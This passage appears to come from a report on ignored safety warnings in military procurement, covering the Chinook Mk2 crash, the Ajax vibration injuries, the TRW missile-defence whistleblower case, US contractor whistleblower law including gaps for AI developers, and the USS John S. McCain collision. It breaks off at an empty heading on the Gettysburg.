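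Between 1996 and 2002, a Scottish court inquiry and two parliamentary committees disagreed with the finding of gross negligence. One of the committees, the Public Accounts Committee, also found the ministry's assurances about the software unconvincing. The ministry replied that nobody had produced new evidence, and that the Mk2 had arrived on time and below budget. Computer Weekly reported that the ministry had refused to publish EDS-Scicon's assessment or to give the committee details of earlier FADEC incidents. Malcolm Rifkind, who had accepted the finding as defense secretary in 1995, later said that officials had given him incomplete information, according to the website Campaign4Change.

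The government set the finding aside in July 2011, on the advice of a review led by Lord Philip, a former Scottish judge. The review concluded that the two officers had misapplied the standard of proof, partly because of poor legal advice. It did not conclude that the software had caused the crash. Parallel Parliament's *Mull of Kintyre Review* (2011) records that the defense secretary, Liam Fox, told Parliament that the exact cause would never be established and that the report did not support allegations of a cover-up of technical faults.

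Fox also cited the Chinook's excellent safety record since 1994. The Register's *Please shut up about the Mull of Kintyre Chinook crash* (2010) had likewise called the fleet a rare success for the ministry. That record is limited evidence about ZD576 because the ministry made nine changes to the FADEC software later in 1994, including one to prevent an engine from shutting down, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 19 March 2001 vol 365 c86W* (2001).

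Nobody knows whether the software played any part in the 29 deaths in the June 1994 crash, so the crash does not prove Boscombe Down right. Its warning was that nobody could verify the software, and that was true in November 1993 regardless of the crash.

The families are still campaigning through the Chinook Justice Campaign, which argues that ZD576 was not airworthy, that Boscombe Down had grounded it, and that the ministry may be keeping other documents sealed. Philip and colleagues dispute the grounding. They write that the June suspension applied only to test flights, that RAF squadrons could keep flying within the existing limits, and that Boscombe Down resumed its tests in October without asking for new limits. But Channel 4 News' *Chinook crash* reports that Fox has since said the ministry may have misled both him and the 2011 review. The families called his statement "game changing"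 and want thorough reform of the ministry.

### Where the Ajax warnings stopped

The British Army ordered 589 Ajax vehicles, in six versions, from General Dynamics UK. Under a 2014 contract, production overlapped with development, as it had for the American weapons that GAO audited in 1985.

Several organizations shared responsibility for Ajax. Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the ministry's purchasing agency, acted as the program office, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) advised DE&S. An Army trials unit drove the early vehicles. Its commander, a lieutenant colonel, reported through a brigadier to a major general. The senior responsible owner, another senior officer, was accountable for the whole program.

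General Dynamics also supplied a calculator that estimated how long a crew could safely stay in a moving vehicle, and much of the argument was about whether to trust it. The Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021) and Sheldon's *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (2023) show how far each warning got.

| Date | Warning | Where it stopped | Why |
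|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to January 2020 | Dstl doubts the vibration tests, and later the calculator | DE&S project team | The team saw Dstl as an adviser without a veto, and General Dynamics disputed the criticism |
| December 2018 | A DE&S safety notice says the design needs an upgrade to reduce vibration | DE&S and General Dynamics | Crews were told to limit their exposure with the calculator in the meantime |
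| December 2019 to February 2020 | The trials commander says the tests may injure soldiers | Brigadier level | DE&S experts reassured him, and he did not use the formal channel for risks to life |
| May 2020 | A safety regulator's report calls for an immediate stop | The regulator itself | Its acting head withdrew the report within a day |
| August 2020 | A short report describes ear damage and vibration injuries | DE&S team leader | He wanted to wait for specialists' measurements |
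| September 2020 | The trials commander asks for the next trials to be postponed | It reached the senior responsible owner | He agreed |

The government later accepted much of this. A minister told the House of Lords that there had been "a series of failures to act" on concerns from experts and soldiers (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 16th December 2021*, 2021).

### The trials commander and the regulator

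On December 4, 2019, the Ajax trials commander compared the plan to "a Chernobyl style approach of known hazard exposure and then medical checks". He wanted engineers to fix the vehicle quickly. That same day, DE&S and General Dynamics signed the 20th version of the safety case for the first vehicles, 13 months late. In it, they acknowledged that they had not fully shown the design to be safe, and they relied on limits on how soldiers used the vehicle, the kind of remedy that the American safety standard ranks last.

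In February 2020 the commander called it "unethical" to rely on the unverified calculator. DE&S's experts met him on February 25 and told him the trials could go ahead safely with controls. General Dynamics had promised to fit instruments to measure the vibration. On February 26 the commander said he had no concerns about the draft instructions. The trials began on March 9 without the instruments.

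The commander could also have passed the risk to the major general through a separate chain for risks to life, but he did not do so until June 2021. He understood that the general would then have to add controls that the commander could not impose himself, and for most of that time the commander had none to suggest. He expected the brigadier to raise the matter if necessary. The brigadier and the Army's equipment safety officer both assumed that the commander would use the formal chain if the trials were unsafe. Each had a sensible reason to leave it to someone else, and the general did not learn until November 2020 that soldiers had reportedly been injured.

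In spring 2020, members of the Army's safety team went outside the chain of command and took their concerns to a regulator inside the ministry. The regulator's staff wrote a report that put vibration first among 11 safety issues. The regulator's acting head withdrew the report because it lacked evidence and had not been reviewed internally, and because DE&S had not had a chance to respond. Sheldon accepts that he acted in good faith, but thinks the program's political sensitivity made senior people at the safety authority more cautious. The senior responsible owner and his counterpart at DE&S probably never read the report.

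### Waiting for better evidence

DE&S staff repeatedly said that the crews' reports were anecdotal and that measurements were needed. But the main way to get measurements was to put soldiers back in the vehicles and expose them to the hazard, and General Dynamics had still not fitted the instruments.

The people who waited had some reasons to. In January 2020 Dstl had 144 open concerns about Ajax and rated 73 of them "red", its most serious grade. Vibration was one of the 73, and nothing marked it as the problem that would stop the program. DE&S also understood that General Dynamics had driven about 10,000 kilometers of track tests without a reported injury. The pandemic made it harder for people to share information informally.

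By the summer, the case for acting had grown stronger. Five soldiers went to the medical center with possible vibration symptoms in July, and three with possible hearing loss in August. That month the Institute of Naval Medicine stopped its own tests about two-thirds of the way through because it feared injuring the crews. In a preliminary report in September, it suggested cutting the top speed from 30 to 20 kilometers per hour, but nobody did.

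Senior officers acted once they understood the danger. On September 24, 2020, the senior responsible owner for Ajax learned that soldiers might have been harmed and agreed to postpone the next trials. In early November, tests showed that noise under the headsets limited safe use to as little as five minutes. He banned driving on November 9, and Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S) told the minister the same day.

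Ajax trials resumed in early 2021, and soldiers again reported symptoms. The trials commander then formally referred the risk to superiors, and the Army stopped all driving on June 25. By December 2021 the ministry had identified 310 people exposed to noise and vibration from the vehicle. Of these, 238 had returned to duty with no effect on their health. Eleven needed long-term limits on their exposure to noise, although seven of them had hearing problems before working on Ajax. Four had left the forces, some for reasons related to hearing loss. The ministry said that Ajax might have contributed to the hearing loss but that it could not establish a causal link. General Dynamics denied that the vehicle was the root cause.

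### New injuries in 2025 and the Simcock Review

In June 2023 the procurement minister, James Cartlidge, said Ajax had "turned the corner", according to the BBC's *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review*. Civil Service World's *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review* reported that the ministry also created new ways for staff to raise concerns and told them to include dissenting views in briefings.

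In November 2025 soldiers fell ill in Ajax vehicles during an exercise called Titan Storm. In June 2026 the minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the ministry was planning a phased return, starting with trials of a few vehicles under strict controls (Lrytas, *Dešimtmetį trunkančios bėdos*, 2026). Deliveries continued, and by September the ministry had accepted 227 of the 589 vehicles, according to *Βρετανικό τεθωρακισμένο Ajax* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026).

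On November 30, 2026, the government published the Simcock Review, which found that the ministry had declared Ajax ready for operations too early. It also identified serious failures in quality, safety and listening to soldiers, but found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers. The ministry accepted the findings, and the commander of the Army's land forces, Zac Stenning, said "we did not listen well enough", according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026).

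The ministry added £2.2 billion to the budget the same day, mainly to maintain and operate the vehicles. This raised the total to £8.5 billion (Lynch, 2026, *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*), or more than £14 million per vehicle. Some of the new money is for a device that automatically adjusts track tension, if it passes its trials. In its 2021 review, the ministry had already identified track tension as a source of the noise and vibration.

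### What the inquiries blamed

In the Chinook case, Day and Wratten blamed the two dead pilots, who could not defend themselves. The Public Accounts Committee later noted that the officers who reviewed the crash were also responsible for keeping the Mk2 flying, although it did not question their integrity. The committee blamed the ministry for how it had specified, bought and tested the software. Philip's review had a narrower task and focused on the unfair procedure and the misunderstood standard of proof.

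None of the Ajax reviews blamed the failure on one person. The 2021 review, led by the ministry's director of health and safety, said that the Army expected soldiers to endure noise and vibration, and that the ministry gave safety less weight than cost, schedule and military capability. It also said General Dynamics had built a vehicle that was not yet fit for purpose. Sheldon's instructions excluded whether the contractor was to blame. He found no misconduct by anyone in the program and pointed to unclear reporting lines, "optimism bias" among senior staff and a target date of July 2020 that they treated as immovable. The Simcock Review also blamed optimism and poor communication.

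Reporting lines explain much of what happened in 2020. Most of the warnings never reached the people who could halt the Ajax trials, and those people acted fairly quickly once they understood the risk. Reporting lines explain less of what happened in 2025, when the ministry declared the vehicle ready too soon even though ministers and the Army's leaders already had two published reviews about its noise and vibration.

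Fear of delay may explain more of the record. Sheldon found that pressure to meet the 2020 date influenced decisions to continue the Ajax trials despite safety concerns. A senior RAF officer showed similar impatience over the Chinook, complaining in a draft memo days after the crash that Boscombe Down's stance "contrasts sharply" with the efforts of front-line units, according to Campaign4Change. Pollard has now promised to base the next steps for Ajax on evidence rather than "artificial timelines".

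## Contractor engineers who took their warnings outside, and the law that covers them, 1996 to 2026

In February 1996 Nira Schwartz, a senior engineer at the American defense contractor TRW, told the company that a piece of its missile-defense software did not work. She demanded that TRW inform the Pentagon and Rockwell, which had hired TRW for the job. TRW fired her in March, and in April she sued it on the government's behalf.

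Boscombe Down's staff advised the Ministry of Defence directly, so officials had to overrule them to proceed. An engineer at a subcontractor has no such advisory role. If the company rejects a warning, the engineer can either drop it or take it outside the company and risk losing their job.

### Telling a warhead from a balloon

The Pentagon wanted an interceptor that would destroy a nuclear warhead in space by colliding with it. An enemy missile can release decoys, such as balloons, along with the warhead. Space has no air to slow the lighter objects, so they all travel together, and the interceptor's final stage, the kill vehicle, has to pick out the warhead. Engineers call this the discrimination problem.

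From 1990 the Pentagon paid three companies to develop competing kill vehicles. One was Rockwell, whose missile-defense work later passed to Boeing, and it gave TRW the discrimination software. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), an audit for two members of Congress, describes how the software was meant to work:

1. An infrared sensor measures the heat coming from each object for tens of seconds.
2. The software extracts features from each object's signal.
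3. It compares those features with reference data, the features that engineers expect each type of object to show.
4. It ranks the objects by how likely each is to be the warhead.

The method depends heavily on the reference data, so it can pick the wrong object if an enemy's decoys do not look as the engineers expected.

TRW also planned to add an Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor, which it hoped would extract extra features from the signals. A Kalman filter estimates something that changes over time, such as an object's position, from noisy measurements. Schwartz helped evaluate the extractor.

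### Was the filter as bad as Schwartz said?

Schwartz reported that the filter could not extract the key features of various objects an enemy might release. Her superiors insisted that the technology performed adequately, according to AFP's *Fired Engineer Says TRW Faked Anti-Missile Test Results* (2000). In her lawsuit, she accused TRW of hiding the failure from the government. She later added claims about the basic discrimination software and about a flight test held after she left.

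Nichols Research, a company that advised the government's project office, tested the filter in 1996 and came to a similar view. In November it reported that the filter needed a great deal of advance knowledge about a signal, was sensitive to noise and was unlikely to improve TRW's software. But Nichols engineers had built their own version from documents, because the project office was limiting contact with the competing contractors. After talking to TRW in 1998, they added several preliminary filters they had left out, and this version did well against simple threats. They told GAO they did not fully understand why the extra filters helped.

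By then, TRW had removed the filter from the software for the flight test. Schwartz's original warning therefore had some independent support, but the filter it concerned never affected a flight.

### The flight of June 24, 1997

In the flight test, a rocket carried Boeing's sensor past a mock warhead and nine decoys to collect data, without trying to hit any of them. The sensor did not cool properly, its power supply produced electrical noise, and it produced more than 200 times as many false alarms as Boeing's requirement allowed. Boeing and TRW nevertheless reported in August 1997 that the sensor's performance was "excellent" and that TRW's software had picked out the mock warhead in the recorded data.

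The following April they disclosed that this result came from about one-third of the signals. Most of the signals they left out came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating. They also left out the last few seconds, which was more contentious. Schwartz alleged that TRW dropped them because the software chose a decoy, while Boeing said the images had blurred as the sensor flew past the objects.

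A later Pentagon inquiry, *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (Godfrey 2007), found about seven more seconds of usable data. In those seconds the software still ranked the mock warhead first, although the probability it gave one decoy rose significantly near the end. Some critics thought 11 more seconds were usable and would have led the software to rank a decoy first. GAO could not settle the question because the contractors' report did not cover the whole flight.

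### The reviews for the Justice Department

Schwartz sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of any money recovered. The Department of Justice, which decides whether to take over such cases, asked the Pentagon's criminal investigators to examine her claims. The investigators needed technical advice.

Nichols ran TRW's basic software through 48 simulated attacks, and it met Boeing's requirement in 45. But the attacks were simple, and Nichols gave the software a perfect description of what each object would look like. Nichols did not use the flight data, citing limited resources, although its engineers thought the work would take two weeks once they had everything they needed.

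The lead investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective about a program it was helping to oversee, so the program office turned to an existing advisory group, the Phase One Engineering Team, which assigned five scientists from three federally funded research centers. In January 1999 the scientists reported that the software was well designed and worked properly, but that it was fragile if the reference data did not closely match what the sensor detected. They relied on flight data that Boeing and TRW had already processed. One of the scientists told GAO this was appropriate because Schwartz had not accused the companies of tampering with the raw data.

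Officials of two scientific societies told GAO that the five were "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical of missile defense, and that a contentious review should include critics. The official who commissioned the review wanted people who already knew the subject and could finish in a month or two, but the review took about eight months.

The Justice Department declined to join the suit in March 1999. It relied mainly on the two reviews, but an Army command had also told it that the companies' bills were not false claims. The command said that a research contract of this kind required only a contractor's "best efforts", so a bill for software that failed was not necessarily false. A second Army legal office recommended against joining, but its attorney had read neither technical review, and the office could not explain to GAO how it had reached its conclusion.

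### What GAO found, and what its analyst said later

On February 28, 2002, GAO published two reports on the flight. It concluded that Boeing and TRW had disclosed the main results and limitations to the project office by April 1998, although words like "excellent" could mislead. It also concluded that neither Nichols nor the five scientists had proved or disproved TRW's claim that its software had found the mock warhead. GAO's *Missile Defense* report (2002) added that nobody else had independently verified the claim.

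The Pentagon and the contractors called the findings irrelevant because the Pentagon had since selected another design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*. Boeing had become the lead company for the whole missile-defense system in April 1998 and had chosen Raytheon's kill vehicle over its own. Schwartz's complaint about TRW's code did not apply to Raytheon's kill vehicle, but that vehicle also had to tell warheads from decoys. The program manager decided to use only one decoy, a large balloon, in its early intercept tests after an independent panel advised that hitting a target was hard enough on its own.

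In December 2005 GAO's lead technical analyst on the case, Subrata Ghoshroy, told Congress that the agency had softened its findings. According to Ghoshroy (2005), GAO's lawyers changed the question from whether the contractors had falsified data to whether they had disclosed the key results. He also doubted that there had ever been an August 1997 meeting at which the contractors supposedly disclosed the problems orally. GAO had admitted that nobody could produce a record of it. The Harvard Crimson reported that the head of GAO replied that three internal investigations had found no merit in Ghoshroy's claims, and that Ghoshroy had agreed to the report before publication. Ghoshroy says he felt he had little choice.

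The change of question mattered legally. According to Ghoshroy, the lawyers reasoned that a contractor has not defrauded the government if it has disclosed the product's problems, however poor the product is.

### How the suit ended

By 2002 Boeing and TRW had asked the government for 40 technical documents for their defense. The government refused to release 38 of them, saying they were classified. In November a magistrate judge, Rosalyn Chapman, ruled that to withhold them on that ground, the government had to formally claim the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. Chapman (2002), in *United States ex rel. Schwartz v. Trw, Inc*, gave it 60 days to do so.

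The Deputy Secretary of Defense made the state secrets claim in January 2003, and the court dismissed the suit in February. Senator Charles Grassley and Representative Howard Berman, who had sponsored the modern False Claims Act, had objected. Berman argued that GAO had already covered many of the allegations in an unclassified report, so a court could hear at least some of them without secret documents (Office of Congressman Howard Berman, *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets*, 2003). The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of another suit in *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005).

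The privilege also hindered an inquiry at MIT. Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who had disputed Patriot's record, alleged that the five scientists' report was fraudulent. Two of the five worked for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and although Postol said he was not accusing them of misconduct, MIT opened an inquiry into their part in the report. *Report to the Provost* (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006) describes how the Missile Defense Agency refused to show classified documents to MIT's chosen investigators, partly because the Pentagon had just withheld some of those documents from the court. When Godfrey finally investigated with full access, he cleared the scientists of misconduct. But he thought they should have mentioned the sensor's faults, and he called the government's and contractors' claims about discrimination "overly broad" and not fully supported by the data.

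TRW responded to Schwartz's warning by firing her. The government examined the warning, but its reviewers were close to the program, and no court decided whether her allegations were true. Salon (2002) reported that she had sent out more than 300 résumés without finding work in her field.

### Michael DeKort and the Coast Guard cutters

Michael DeKort, an engineer at Lockheed Martin, had more success with claims that were narrower and easier to check. He worked on the electronics of patrol boats that the Coast Guard was lengthening from 110 to 123 feet, and he complained to his managers about unsafe cables, blind spots in the cameras and equipment that might fail in bad weather. In August 2006, after his complaints inside the company had failed, he posted a video about the faults on YouTube. In February 2007 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general confirmed that the contractors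 had installed cables that did not meet the low-smoke requirement and outdoor equipment that did not meet the weather requirements. The inspector general also found that the cameras and the disputed cable shielding satisfied the contract. The Coast Guard had already withdrawn all eight boats in November 2006 because of a different fault, structural problems in their hulls.

### Four routes outside the company

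Employees of American defense contractors now have four main routes, which overlap. The main protection against retaliation is section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code, often called the Defense Contractor Whistleblower Protection Act.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Whom to tell | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4701 | Employees of Pentagon contractors, subcontractors and grantees | Gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or lawbreaking related to a contract or grant; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, an inspector general, GAO, Pentagon contract officials, law enforcement, a court or grand jury, or a company official responsible for dealing with misconduct | Reinstatement, back pay, other damages and legal costs |
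| False Claims Act | Almost anyone with evidence of fraud | Knowingly false claims for government money | A federal court, in a sealed suit, with the evidence going to the Justice Department | A share of the money recovered; for retaliation, reinstatement and double back pay |
| Pentagon hotline | Anyone | Fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement | The Pentagon's inspector general | Possibly an investigation; no payment |
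| Congress | Anyone, but section 4701 protects only contractors' staff | Any concern, but protection only for those in the first row | A member of Congress or a committee's staff | Possibly a hearing or a GAO audit; the remedies in the first row |

Section 4701 protects employees who reasonably believe what they report, even if they can't prove it. An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The Pentagon then decides whether to order a remedy. If it refuses, or does nothing for 210 days, the employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A court in Hawaii let such a case proceed in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). An IT specialist who had first gone to the inspector general said BAE Systems had fired him for reporting improper sales of equipment.

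This law would have helped Schwartz more than the version in force in 1996. She worked for a subcontractor and complained to her own company, and the statute covered neither situation until Congress expanded it in 2013.

Whistleblowers can receive far more under the False Claims Act. They get 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government joins the case, and 25 to 30 percent if they win without it. In another case against TRW, a former financial executive received $27.2 million of a $111 million settlement (Phillips & Cohen's *Northrop Grumman pays $111 million to settle qui tam case*). But someone in Schwartz's position has poor odds, since Army lawyers told GAO that fewer than 10 percent of these suits succeeded when the Justice Department did not join. That figure is more than 20 years old and covers lawsuits rather than retaliation complaints, so it does not measure how often inspectors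 general uphold contractors' complaints.

A hotline complaint takes little effort, but the person who makes it has little control over the result. In May 2026 a federal court dismissed a former contractor employee's attempt to force the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general to act on a complaint, according to HRD's *Court tosses bid to force EPA whistleblower report against federal contractor* (2026). Going to Congress led to the fullest public account of Schwartz's allegations, but GAO took 18 months to produce it, and by then the Pentagon had moved on to another design.

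### When the evidence is secret

None of these laws gives a contractor's employee a new right to disclose classified information. An engineer with a classified concern has to find a recipient who holds the right clearance and needs to know the information. Even a lawful disclosure may be of little use in court if the government withholds the evidence.

The government has claimed this privilege in suits over several of the weapons described earlier. In 1991 an appeals court ruling by Judge Winter upheld the dismissal of a suit against companies that made the missile defenses of the frigate *Stark*. In 2008 the Secretary of the Army claimed the privilege over Patriot's identification and classification systems in a suit over the death of the Navy pilot Nathan White, and the court dismissed that suit too. The privilege can also defeat a retaliation claim. According to the Federation of American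 Scientists, a court dismissed a former CIA officer's suit on those grounds in 2015.

The state secrets privilege may still apply after information has been reported publicly. The Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege* explains that the Supreme Court has applied it to apparently public information that the government had never officially confirmed.

The government can also end a False Claims Act suit without invoking the privilege. The Ninth Circuit (2015) repeated that the government may dismiss even a meritorious case over the whistleblower's objections. The government dismissed that suit partly to avoid disclosing classified information, according to a summary by Midpage.

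A lawsuit over secret technology can still go forward when the government wants it to. Robert Ferro sued TRW over unreliable transistors in government satellites, and this time the Justice Department pursued the case. Northrop Grumman, which had bought TRW, settled it for $325 million in 2009. The Department of Justice (2009) said that the companies had misrepresented the parts' reliability and concealed material facts. Government lawyers built secure facilities on both coasts to discuss the classified evidence, according to Phillips & Cohen's *Largest defense contractor whistleblower case*. In the same settlement, the government paid Northrop $325 million for an unrelated claim the company had against it, so Northrop's net cost was much smaller than the amount it paid.

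### Where the law leaves AI developers exposed

Suppose an AI company supplies a model that labels vehicles in drone video. One of the company's engineers finds that the model often mistakes ambulances for military trucks when the picture is poor. How well the law protects that engineer depends on several facts unrelated to how dangerous the fault is.

Whether an engineer is protected may depend on the type of agreement the company has with the Pentagon. The Pentagon buys many prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which avoid most procurement rules, and it used one for its $200 million deal with OpenAI in June 2025. Section 4701 protects employees of companies that hold contracts or grants, but the statute authorizing these agreements defines them as neither. If the AI company also has an ordinary Pentagon contract, its engineer has a better argument for protection, at least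 when reporting a danger to public safety. Without such a contract, its staff may not be covered. The False Claims Act doesn't have this gap, because it applies to any false request for government money.

Section 4701 covers subcontractors, but it is arguable whether an AI company counts as one if it only licenses its ordinary commercial model to a firm that builds it into a military system. The AI company's engineers may not know how the military uses the model. In the TRW case, the project office had an engineer on site at Boeing but relied on Boeing to oversee TRW.

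Section 4701 does not apply when the customer is an intelligence agency. That excludes work for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which in 2023 took over parts of Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone and satellite images. A separate law forbids retaliation against employees of intelligence contractors but leaves enforcement to the executive branch.

The widest gap in protection concerns faults that break no law. If the contract sets no accuracy standard for poor images, and the company has told the Pentagon about its test results, there may be no false claim or violation. The engineer would have to argue that the fault is a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". That argument might work for ambulances, but it would be much harder to make about a planning tool that gives officers mediocre advice, or a model whose errors nobody has yet measured.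 Schwartz's dispute was partly of this kind, because the Army thought a research contractor owed only its best efforts.

### The federal AI bill and California's law

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. The Senate bill went to the committee that handles labor law, and neither bill had become law by the end of that year. As introduced, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three things:

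- a violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI
- a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let a foreign power acquire advanced AI, for example by theft

Under the bill, contractor engineers could report to federal authorities, Congress or someone with authority inside the company. A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if the department had not ruled within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. The protection would apply whatever the type of Pentagon agreement, and because the bill mentions national security, it would cover reports of some dangerous faults that break no law. It would not remove the state secrets privilege.

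California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is narrower. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

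The employee can report a concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. A court can order the company to stop retaliating and pay the employee's legal fees. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also have an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported the concern.

SB 53 would probably not help the engineer with the ambulance problem. Errors in reading drone video might kill only a few people at a time, and the engineer may not work in a safety role. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which includes much of what the Pentagon does with a model. Another California law protects employees in any job, but only if they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. Neither statute covers a company's own objection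 to a military use, such as Anthropic's in 2026, which is a contract dispute.

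## The USS John S. McCain collision and the dispute over causes, 2017 to 2024

On August 21, 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* swerved into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. No engineer at the company that built the ship's touch-screen steering system is on record as objecting to it the way Nira Schwartz objected to TRW's software. The crews who used the system did complain, but they mostly worked around its faults.

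### A bridge for three sailors

In the early 2000s the Navy wanted to modernize its destroyers and run them with fewer people. A dozen or more sailors could be on a destroyer's bridge at once, but with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS), which replaced most of the old controls with touch screens, as few as three could steer the ship. Northrop Grumman won the first contract in July 2008, and the first destroyer with the system put to sea three years later. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for ProPublica in 2019, reported that the Navy had committed almost half a billion dollars to fit the system to more than 60 destroyers.

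According to *Machine Failing*, replacing mechanical throttles with touch screens went against the design principles of the Navy's own human-factors experts, and nobody consulted them about this work. If they never saw the design, they could not have warned anyone about it. Bridge builders did not have to follow the experts' principles. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's ship programs, said that no Navy specification covered bridge design, so shipbuilders had a large say in it (USNI News, *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls*, 2019).

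The Navy had used these experts on another destroyer, the DDG 1000. The U.S. Navy's *FY11 Naval HSI Management Plan* (2010) describes how its human-performance laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, built a full-size mock-up of that ship's bridge for $20,000. The mock-up led to 19 design changes and, by the Navy's estimate, avoided $22 million in costs. That estimate may be too high, since the plan was promoting this kind of work, but even 1 percent of it would be 11 times the cost of the mock-up.

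### What crews did to work around it

Navy technicians sometimes disabled the touch screen so that an accidental tap would not move the rudder. In 2014 officials discovered that one component malfunctioned if it tracked more than 150 ships at once. They told sailors to delete tracked ships before the total reached the limit, and to drop a feed of data about nearby ships if it overloaded the system.

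The *McCain* received the IBNS in 2016, and the system soon began to crash. Technicians who came aboard in January 2017 could not reproduce the error, but they told the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, that the "potential for these types of failures is inherent". By March the ship's engineers were calling the system "unstable". In August it raised 63 alerts, mostly about steering, and most were quickly fixed. Senior commanders had waived the requirement for a specially trained technician on board, so the crew usually rebooted it.

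Sanchez had discussed the automated functions with two other captains, and all three thought the functions were too complex for crowded waters. He often ran the system in a backup mode that removed some of them. The Navy's later review of the collision, quoted in a U.S. Naval Institute article, found that the display on the steering console was "so dense that it was unusable" and that crews automatically switched modes.

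The technicians and engineers had warned about the system, and their captain believed them. The *McCain* was on its way to Singapore, where programmers were to check the IBNS, when it collided with the tanker. But the warnings had not reached far beyond the ship. According to Miller and colleagues, the Navy's system for tracking problems with major ship equipment contained no report mentioning the IBNS until 2018.

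The warnings were also about crashes and false alarms. No published account identifies anyone who warned before the collision that a sailor could easily send the steering to the wrong station, or might not notice that the two propellers were turning at different speeds. Navy investigators later referred to "known vulnerabilities" that nobody had clearly explained to crews, so someone evidently knew of at least some of them.

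### Three minutes and 19 seconds

At about 4:35 a.m. the IBNS raised another false alarm, and Sanchez ordered the helmsman to switch to backup mode. In normal mode, two sailors had to press buttons before steering could pass from one station to another. In backup mode, a sailor at one station could take control without the other sailor's consent, so that the crew could still steer from elsewhere if an attack destroyed the bridge. Sanchez did not know that he had removed this safeguard, and the manual on board was three years out of date.

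Shortly before 5:20, Dakota Bordeaux, a sailor who had steered the ship only six times before, took over the helm. Sanchez saw him struggling to manage both steering and speed and told a second sailor, Dontrius Mitchell, to control the speed from the next station. During the transfer, control of the steering also moved to Mitchell's station. Investigators concluded that someone had pressed the wrong button, although the sailors involved denied it. The only sign of the change was a small box of green text on each screen.

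When Bordeaux turned the wheel and nothing happened, he called out that he had lost steering, but the ship could still be steered from Mitchell's station.

The crew was also transferring control of the two propellers, one at a time, and they became unlinked in the process. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, Mitchell reduced the speed of the left propeller only. The right one kept driving the ship at about 20 knots and pushed it to the left. With physical throttles, Mitchell might have felt that the two levers were in different positions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a civilian agency that also investigated, found that the touch screen lacked that cue, according to Task & Purpose.

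Officers then tried to pass the steering to a station at the back of the ship. A sailor there pressed a large red button to take control. Many of the crew believed that the matching button on the bridge would send control to the back, so a sailor on the bridge pressed it. This returned the steering to the bridge. Control changed hands three times in 16 seconds. The tanker hit the ship at 5:23:58, three minutes and 19 seconds after Bordeaux called out.

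The false alarms that the engineers had complained about contributed to the collision indirectly. They led Sanchez to distrust the automation and turn it off, which made the fatal mix-up possible.

### Who paid, and what the fleet asked for

The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the design of the controls had made the crew's errors more likely. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations, according to the NTSB findings reprinted by PassageMaker.

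The Navy charged Sanchez with homicide, then dropped the charge when he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. He received a reprimand and forfeited $6,000. Jeffery Butler, the chief petty officer responsible for training the helmsmen, had received an hour or less of instruction on the system. He also pleaded guilty, and a judge denied his request to keep his rank, which was worth about $200,000 in retirement pay. The Navy fired or forced out five more senior commanders, including four admirals. Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone responsible for developing or fielding the IBNS.

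A Navy spokesman maintained that the system had not played a major role and blamed complacency, disregard for procedures and other human failings. A collision two months earlier gives some support for treating the crew and its training as the main cause. The *Fitzgerald*, a destroyer from the same fleet that did not have the IBNS, had hit a cargo ship, and seven sailors had died. But the Navy also changed the controls. After the collisions it surveyed its crews, and Galinis said the most frequent response was "just give us the throttles that we can use". He called the survey "eye-opening" and admitted that the Navy had made the controls "overly complex".

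In 2019 the Navy announced that it would add physical throttles, starting in the summer of 2020, and fit them to 32 existing destroyers over seven years. Northrop Grumman got the work. *Machine Failing* reports no evidence that the redesign would include users' input. That seems too harsh, since the Navy added the throttles because of what crews told it. But it could have asked crews the same question in 2008, before it ran miles of cable through its ships.

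### The *Gettysburg*, December 2024

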